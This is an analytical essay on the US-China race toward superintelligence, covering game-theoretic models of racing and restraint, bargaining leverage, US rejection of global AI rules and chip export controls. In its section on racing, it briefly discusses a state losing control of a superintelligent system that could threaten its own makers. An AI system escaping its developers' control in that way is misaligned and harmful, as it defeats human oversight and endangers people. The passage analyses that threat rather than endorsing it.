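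The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. In the largest set Roussel and colleagues cite, covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such estimates are far below 47%. In the worked example, a 15% risk would make restraint possible only if each government counted a catastrophe as a loss of at least 2.9 times the prize. Whether restraint is possible therefore depends largely on how much worse than defeat governments think a catastrophe would be, which surveys of researchers cannot establish.

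The model also makes a pause look more attractive than a real moratorium would probably be. If both states pause in the model, one still obtains superintelligence, at no risk, so the choice is between careless and perfectly careful development. Under a real moratorium, nobody would obtain superintelligence. Each state in the model also chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats.

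The evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is also thin. It consists largely of open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. The later American refusals in Paris and at the Security Council suggest that public concern has not translated into American support for common limits. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is another author, so the preprint isn't independent support for his earlier paper.

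### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from its supporters' own premises. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. It argues that a state that races under these conditions faces three dangers and must escape all of them to benefit.

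One danger is war, because a weapon that could defeat any rival would also threaten that rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival would then have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state avoids such an attack only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself. A project this large is unlikely to stay secret, and if the rival expects to win, the racing state cannot be sure that it will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

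The racing state could also lose control of its own system. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves little time to develop ways to control the system, and an uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would threaten its maker too.

Even a system that obeys its makers could destroy the political order it was meant to defend, because the few people who controlled it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race might end liberal democracy in the United States.

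These dangers affect which game describes the race because they reduce the value of racing alone as well as racing together. In the worked example, suppose each of the three dangers has an independent 20% chance of ruining a lone racer. The racer then has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of escaping all three, so the total risk is about 49%, just above the threshold for restraint. At 15% each, the total risk is only 39% and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore holds only if the risks are large or a government considers ruin much worse than defeat.

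Its weakest part is probably the danger to democracy. The leaders who decide whether to race may expect to control the system themselves, and some would count that as a benefit. An authoritarian government has no democracy to lose, though it might still fear a coup by whoever runs the project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion and explain why they doubt the winner would gain so much power. A rival that is slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, and it can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If such countermeasures cut the lone racer's chance of keeping the prize from 0.9 to 0.6, the threshold in the worked example falls from 47% to 21%. This strengthens the case for restraint, because governments don't have to believe in a very high risk of catastrophe to accept it.

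They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous ability helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind. In a race, the developer may learn of the danger and carry on.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma in three steps. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, but the order of the payoffs stays the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to mutual restraint. Racing is still the safer choice, because a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which they justify by the benefits that co-operation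 and deterrence would bring. Their result therefore assumes that an agreement, once made, would reduce the danger.

### Why a government may race all the same

Governments act on the risk they perceive, and their perceptions may differ. Suppose that, in the worked example, one government puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 60% and the other at 10%. The doubtful government expects a payoff of 0.81 from racing alone and 0.475 from restraint, so it races. The worried government can foresee this and does better by racing too, with an expected payoff of 0.20 rather than 0.04. One sceptical power is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks will probably end in catastrophe, and better evidence about the danger helps only if it convinces both governments.

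A government can also take the danger seriously and still decide to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman, who argue against racing, give an example. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad would choose the 10% risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind, but a government that puts its own state's survival first may disagree.

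American policy statements express more concern about losing than about accidents. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Critics of a moratorium also point to Chinese plans. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Elections can make leaders more short-sighted still, since the drawbacks of holding back come immediately, while the benefits may come after a president has left office.

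Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. A government that announces a race may persuade its rival to join one. The calculation with 10% and 20% leaves this out, because it treats the chance of a Chinese project as fixed. If American restraint, or an agreement that China could verify, reduced that chance from 20% to less than 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

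## What the leading state gains by acting alone

A leading state can often do fairly well without any agreement. A state's fallback is what it gets if the parties fail to agree, and a better fallback lets it demand more. A powerful state therefore has a reason to improve its own fallback, or worsen its rival's, before it negotiates.

### How a fallback sets the terms

Suppose the leading state has 50 points without a deal and the follower has 40. Together they could have 100, so a deal creates a gain of 10. If they split the gain evenly, the leader ends up with 55 and the follower with 45. In general, if *T* is the total under a deal, *a* the leader's fallback and *b* the follower's, the leader gets

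(T + a − b) / 2.

The leader's share rises by half a point for every point it adds to its own fallback or takes off its rival's.

The leader could act first and cut the follower's fallback to 20, perhaps by closing a market or forming a club that excludes the follower. A deal would then create a gain of 30, and an even split would give the leader 65 and the follower 35. The follower would sign because 35 is better than 20, even though it had 40 before the leader acted. The total is still 100, so the leader's ten extra points come entirely from the follower.

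| Situation | Leader's fallback | Follower's fallback | Gain from a deal | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Leader cuts the follower's fallback | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| The same, but it costs the leader 10 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A shared danger costs each side 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |

A leading state can gain from pressure that hurts it, as long as the pressure hurts the follower more. A danger that threatens both equally makes a deal more valuable but doesn't change how they divide the gains. Warnings of catastrophe may therefore persuade a leading state to negotiate, but only if it believes them, and without softening its terms. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump dismissed claims that AI could "kill us all", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push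 to UN Security Council* reports. A government that takes that view will think it loses little by refusing a deal.

The even split is only a convenient assumption, and a more patient state would probably get more. The follower can also rebuild its fallback, for instance by learning to make what the leader refused to sell. If its fallback returns to 40, the terms return to 55 and 45, and the leader has taken losses to apply pressure that brought no lasting gain.

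### Joining and still losing

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this ability "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). One of his cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada concluded a trade agreement in the late 1980s, and Mexico then risked losing investment and sales to Canada. On Gruber's account, Mexico's leaders joined because the position they had preferred no longer existed. Others argue that the Mexican government wanted a treaty to protect its market reforms from later governments, in which case membership was a real gain. It would be similarly unclear whether China gained from an AI agreement it joined under pressure, because its signature would show only that joining was better than its remaining alternatives.

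Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that states often agree that co-operation would help them all but disagree about what form it should take, and that power then decides which form they adopt. The United States could photograph other countries from satellites without their help. Many of those countries wanted a right of prior consent but never got it. Radio frequencies turned out differently, because transmitters in neighbouring countries interfere with one another and even a strong state needs the others to co-ordinate. Weaker states used that need, and their votes in the International Telecommunication Union, to win better terms.

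If AI follows the same pattern, the United States can largely ignore other states on tasks it can do alone, such as safety research. China has more leverage on weakest-link tasks, where the result depends on the state that does the least, such as guarding model weights. But China can demand something in return for its help only if the United States thinks the task matters.

### Leaders that pay for order or bind themselves

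In other theories, a dominant state is more generous. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s lasted so long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. Steadying it meant buying other countries' surplus goods, lending through the downturn and rescuing banks in a crisis. A sufficiently large state gains enough from stability to make paying for these things itself worthwhile, even if other states benefit without contributing.

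A leading state could supply AI safety by paying for tests and research and giving the results away. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the US government had tested new models with their developers and set up clearing houses for fixing software weaknesses. According to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, Trump claimed more broadly at the November summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that American super intelligence was bringing growth to people all over the world.

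Duncan Snidal objected to Kindleberger's theory in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). A dominant state may force others to pay for the order it wants, so the order need not benefit them. Nor does co-operation have to end when the leader declines, and a weaker leader may even be a better partner. Suppose a safety programme costs 30 and is worth 40 to the leader and 15 to the follower. The leader will pay for it alone. If the programme's value to the leader falls to 25, it will no longer pay alone, but both states still gain if the leader pays 18 and the follower 12.

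John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a leading state might limit its own power. A state that emerges from a great war far ahead of the others can dominate them, withdraw, or accept institutions that restrain everyone, itself included. Restraint reassures weaker states, which then comply more willingly, so the leading state needs less coercion. If the institutions last, they also keep favourable terms in place for the leading state after its advantage has shrunk. Ikenberry's main example is the American-led order after 1945, with its alliances and economic institutions.

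That bargain appeals mostly to a leader that expects to decline. Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins" superintelligence "wins", and a state that expects to win for good has no reason to plan for a time when it is weaker. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the win would be permanent, the United States may be passing up its best chance to write rules that would outlast its lead.

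Washington has so far sought other countries' acceptance through exports. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told partner countries that full self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic and that sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Many partners are not reassured. The Atlantic Council describes governments that want to buy from local suppliers and keep data at home, although in early 2026 it considered the threat to American sales more a risk than a reality. Ikenberry's theory implies that this mistrust should harm the leading state, but the harm still seems small.

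### The American case against global rules

The administration's position has barely changed in over a year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that in September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He repeated that position a year later at the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that on 19 November 2026 Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that super intelligence had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

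After meeting Xi in September, Trump gave one reason for acting alone. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as The Irish Times reports. Bucknall and colleagues found that joint safety work can reveal how to build better models. The state that is behind usually has more to learn from such an exchange. This is a good reason to keep models and laboratories closed, but a weak reason to reject a shared definition of an incident or the alert channel that Trump had just accepted.

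The administration also fears that rivals could capture global bodies. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, it complained that many international efforts favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. At the APEC summit later that year, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, and Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, the Associated Press reports. In a body where every state has one vote, such a bloc could easily outvote the United States.

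The risk of capture, however, depends on the voting rules. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block its most important decisions. It could demand similar protection in an AI body. If it refuses to join, the Chinese-led organisation can write standards without American objections. Staying outside international bodies also makes it hard to counter Chinese influence in them, which is an aim of the Action Plan.

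Trump's third reason is that regulation could let China overtake the United States. This objection is strongest against a limit on capability. Suppose a treaty bans models above a level that American companies have already reached and Chinese companies will reach in several months. The American companies would have to stop at once, while the Chinese companies could keep advancing until they caught up, so the same rule for both would erase the American lead. The objection is weaker against duties to report incidents or test models before release, which would slow the leader much less.

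Kratsios also told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and proposed that international bodies share best practices instead, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Treaties are hard to amend, so governments that write detailed rules early may be stuck with the wrong ones. This concern is serious, but negotiators could address much of it by agreeing on procedures first and reviewing any limits regularly.

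His alternative is for each country to regulate for its own people. He said the government's "primary responsibility" is to ensure that advances benefit American citizens and protect their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reports that he advised other governments to "do the same for your people". As the June breach in Australia showed, such rules do little to constrain foreign developers. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes Trump's promise to watch super intelligence "closely through the Department of Justice", but this protects foreigners only if American officials choose to act for them. Country-by-country regulation therefore leaves victims of cross-border harm dependent on the leading state's goodwill.

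### How long the lead is and whether it buys time

Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot", but he has given no measure. Published estimates suggest a lead of months rather than years. In a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a combined index of benchmark results to estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

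Neither estimate covers the models of late 2026. Both leave out unreleased systems, so the true lead may be longer if American companies withhold their best models. The American advantage in computing power could also widen the gap if AI systems take over more of the research. But a model some months behind is good enough for many purposes. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

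Supporters of an American lead often argue that it buys time for safety, since a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei partly reflected this view in a September 2026 essay, where he called for slower development, continued restrictions on chip sales to China, and co-operation with China on the pace of progress. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the argument some support, because its leading team becomes more careful as its lead grows.

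But a lead allows only a limited amount of delay. With a seven-month lead, American developers could delay for three months to fix a dangerous flaw and still be four months ahead. A second three-month delay would leave them one month ahead, and a third would put China in front. Each delay may reduce the lead by less in practice if Chinese developers partly rely on American models to advance, because they would have less to copy while American progress paused. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract abilities from American models.

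A company's lead over its domestic competitors may be much shorter than the country's lead over China. If OpenAI stops alone, Anthropic or Google may overtake it long before a Chinese company does. OpenAI nevertheless dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition does not rule out all restraint. But the main American developers would have to slow down together to use the national lead for safety, and that probably requires an agreement among them or a law. Kratsios has instead promised "permissionless innovation", which leaves each company to decide whether to use the lead for caution.

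### Who gains by waiting

Whether a lead is growing or shrinking matters as much as its size. A leader whose advantage is shrinking wants rules early, while its rival has a reason to stall. Suppose the two states that start with fallbacks of 50 and 40 will each have 45 from the second year onward. A deal signed now would give the leader 55 a year and the follower 45, while a deal signed a year from now would give each of them 50. Over three years, the follower would get 135 by signing now and 140 by waiting, with its fallback of 40 in the first year and 50 in each of the next two. The leader would get 165 from the early deal and 150 from the late one.

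The leader can still secure an early agreement by offering the follower 47 a year. Over the three years, the follower then gets 141 and the leader gets 159, so both do better than they would by waiting. But the follower might demand new terms once it has caught up, and the leader might foresee this and not make the offer.

A growing lead reverses these interests. If the fallbacks were going to become 60 for the leader and 30 for the follower, a later deal would give them 65 and 35, so the follower would want to sign now and the leader would rather wait.

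The two governments' public positions are consistent with a growing US lead. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Security Council for a global framework "at an early date", while the United States refused one. Yet China risks little by asking for rules that Washington is certain to reject. David Sacks claims that China has "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. He opposes committing to a slowdown himself, so his claim needs independent support. If it is true, Beijing may want a framework that doesn't limit its own progress.

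Both sides might also expect to gain by waiting. If Washington expects a later deal to give it 65 out of 100 and Beijing expects one to give it 50, no division can satisfy them both. At least one of them is wrong, but neither has to find out until the lead has visibly grown or shrunk.

### Why a leader's promise is doubtful

Even a generous offer may fail if the follower doubts that the leader will honour it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to conflict and still fail to reach one, because one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

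Suppose the follower must slow its own AI programme to join, so that it falls to 20 if the leader then walks out. If the leader stays, the follower gets 45. It would have 40 without any deal, so it should join only if the probability *q* that the leader stays satisfies

45q + 20(1 − q) ≥ 40, which means q ≥ 80%.

A follower that sees a 70% chance of the leader keeping the agreement would refuse an offer of 45 but accept 50. A leader with a reputation for leaving agreements therefore gains less from its strength than it otherwise would.

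Pressure can partly replace trust. Suppose the leader has already cut the follower's fallback, its payoff without a deal, to 20 and now offers 35, and the follower would get 10 if the leader abandoned the deal. A 40% chance that the leader stays is then enough for the follower to sign. But the follower will want to leave as soon as its fallback rises above 35, so the agreement is not self-enforcing and lasts only as long as the pressure works.

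The American record gives a follower reason for doubt. On 7 January 2026, Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The order did not complete every withdrawal that day. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, and leaving the UN climate convention takes a year from formal notice. None of the 66 exists mainly to govern AI. The list includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defences, but not the International Telecommunication Union. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence about AI policy, and matters more as evidence that a president can order many exits at once without a vote in Congress.

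American AI policy has also changed between presidents. Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that Trump had repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which had limited AI exports and put India in a second tier of partners. India gained from the repeal, but it also learned that its access to American technology can change with an election.

Governments can reduce the problem by making agreements that require less trust at a time. In late 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to relax some trade and technology controls for one year, so neither had to rely on the other's promise for long. An agreement to hold back frontier AI would probably need to last longer, and the leading state would then have to make it harder for itself to withdraw. A law passed by Congress would bind the United States more firmly than a president's promise, because the next president could not repeal it alone.

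Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies". China may sincerely want this, or it may be using the demand as an excuse for delay. Washington could test this by applying safety rules to its own developers first, but Trump has argued that the United States needs no new regulations specific to AI.

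## Chip controls and supply-chain alliances as instruments of pressure

The United States has tried to weaken China's fallback mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of these chips at once, and very few companies can make the chips. Since October 2022 Washington has used export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, and since December 2025 it has gathered friendly suppliers into a coalition called Pax Silica. Neither policy is aimed at AI safety, but both could affect a safety agreement, because they change what each side can demand and because states that control the supply of chips could cut off a party that broke the agreement.

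### Why chips give leverage

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips behind frontier AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC needs machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. American firms also supply design software and production tools that advanced factories cannot easily replace.

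The United States applies its chip controls to foreign companies through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad falls under American export law if certain American technology or equipment helped to produce it. For example, if a Chinese company orders an AI chip from TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC may need an American licence because its factory uses American tools. If TSMC ignored the rule, it could lose access to those tools. When the United States tightened the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

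The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because users gain from sharing them. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. In one of their cases, SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange payments, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. The power lasts only while the target has no alternative, and using it gives the target a strong reason to build one.

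### From chip sales to rented computing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said its early rules aimed to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips critical for military advantage. The rules of October 2022 required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions with slower links for China. A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which relates computing power to a chip's size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

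In December 2024 BIS extended its controls further up the supply chain, restricting high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and more foreign-made items (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024)). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members can receive listed goods only under licence (Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024)). In September 2025 it extended the list to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. This change could affect tens of thousands of companies, according to Liu's *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (2025).

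Washington has also loosened some controls. It suspended the subsidiary rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and the following month Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that it remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

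Chinese companies could meanwhile rent better chips. The rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centres in South-East Asia supplied the rented chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. He thought much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

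On 16 November 2026 BIS restricted this trade by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 "more advanced" chips, presumably Nvidia's newer generation. The limit is low by either estimate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, a close relative of the H100, which is nearly three times the 750-chip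 estimate.

The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. American companies do not get this exemption when they rent chips abroad to Chinese customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. Data centres must also supply records about their customers, and these records might one day help inspectors too.

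BIS will judge applications case by case, so the restriction isn't a complete ban (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)). Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was outside the export rules, but it now maintains that the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring them under the rules, but it has not become law.

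### Evidence on what the controls have done

It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, but gives no amounts.

The older controls on chipmaking machines have had a clearer effect. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes Huawei's AI processors on older deep ultraviolet ones. Industry insiders put the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). At that rate, a factory must process twice as many silicon wafers for the same output. David Dai of the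 broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

China has compensated partly by buying more machines. According to one estimate, its factories have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. This rise is the best available evidence that the controls encourage substitutes, but it does not show how much of the growth they caused. China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022, and some of these tools would have been sold without the controls.

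Smuggling weakens the controls, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nvidia stopped selling to about half of its Asian buyers in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, diverted chips to China, but one suspected case is little help in estimating the total.

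Bessent said that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. He is defending his own government's policy, and orders may also have been weak because, until November, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. If H200 orders rise once the rentals stop, China's domestic chips were probably not good enough to replace American ones.

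Other testimony also comes from people with something to gain. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, opposes strict controls. Dario Amodei supports them, and his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He would benefit if the ban ended, but a company seeking investors and customers also has reasons to play down such a weakness.

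The chip controls have probably limited China's computing power more than the quality of its best models. In early 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China, but Chinese models trailed by only months. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the controls explain only part of the difference in computing power.

### China's objections and countermeasures

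China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of one country's law against conduct in another, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

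China has supply-chain hubs of its own. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, but only 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use these minerals. In December 2024, after the new American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements. Rare earths are used in magnets for motors, missiles and many other products. China widened those controls in October, shortly after the American rule on subsidiaries.

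In the truce that followed, China suspended the wider rare earth controls and the minerals ban, and the United States suspended its subsidiary rule. This is a fairly clear case of successful counter-pressure. Bloomberg, in a report in The Straits Times, also judges that China's export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Having better chips doesn't automatically give a country the stronger position if its rival can stop its factories.

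China answered the rule of November 2026 more mildly than it had threatened. Eight days later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. A separate pause on rare earth controls runs until 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports for military use remained in force. China therefore kept the threat available while giving up little. Restoring the full controls would probably end the truce and would give American buyers more reason to develop other mines and refineries.

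### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is partly a response to that Chinese leverage. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could exploit them. The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. In it, members "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but they promise almost nothing specific. By mid-2026 the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes the criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused, and finds few tangible results beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed trusted cargo through Panama.

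Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow, Anews reported, citing the Financial Times.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which defines two things to protect: sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. The State Department proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of super intelligence in key sectors, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience.

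The declaration doesn't mention testing models, reporting incidents or limiting dangerous development. It comes closest to safety when it mentions technology whose "misuse" could threaten economic and national security, and the working group on security could perhaps take up protecting model weights. But safety isn't the coalition's main purpose. Helberg has described it as part of winning the AI race (Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*). At its June summit he said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI, Critical Minerals*.

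Membership also offers little protection from American pressure. Singapore signed on 15 November, and the next day BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips. China objects to the coalition. According to VOA (2026), its Foreign Ministry said the technology should benefit all humanity and opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### How CoCom kept allies in line

The United States ran a much stricter coalition than Pax Silica during the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris from 1950 and eventually had 17 members. It had no treaty, but its members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc and China, and any exception needed every member's consent. Pax Silica has no common list and gives its members no veto over one another's exports.

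The United States held CoCom together with threats and concessions. Under the Battle Act of 1951 it could stop aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents made exceptions for close allies. It also agreed in 1954 to shorten the lists of embargoed goods. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for trade with China, and other members followed.

Direct coercion of allies had mixed results. In 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measure within months. Punishment worked better when an ally had broken a rule it accepted. Toshiba Machine of Japan and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress then barred their products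 from the American market for three years, and Japan tightened its own controls.

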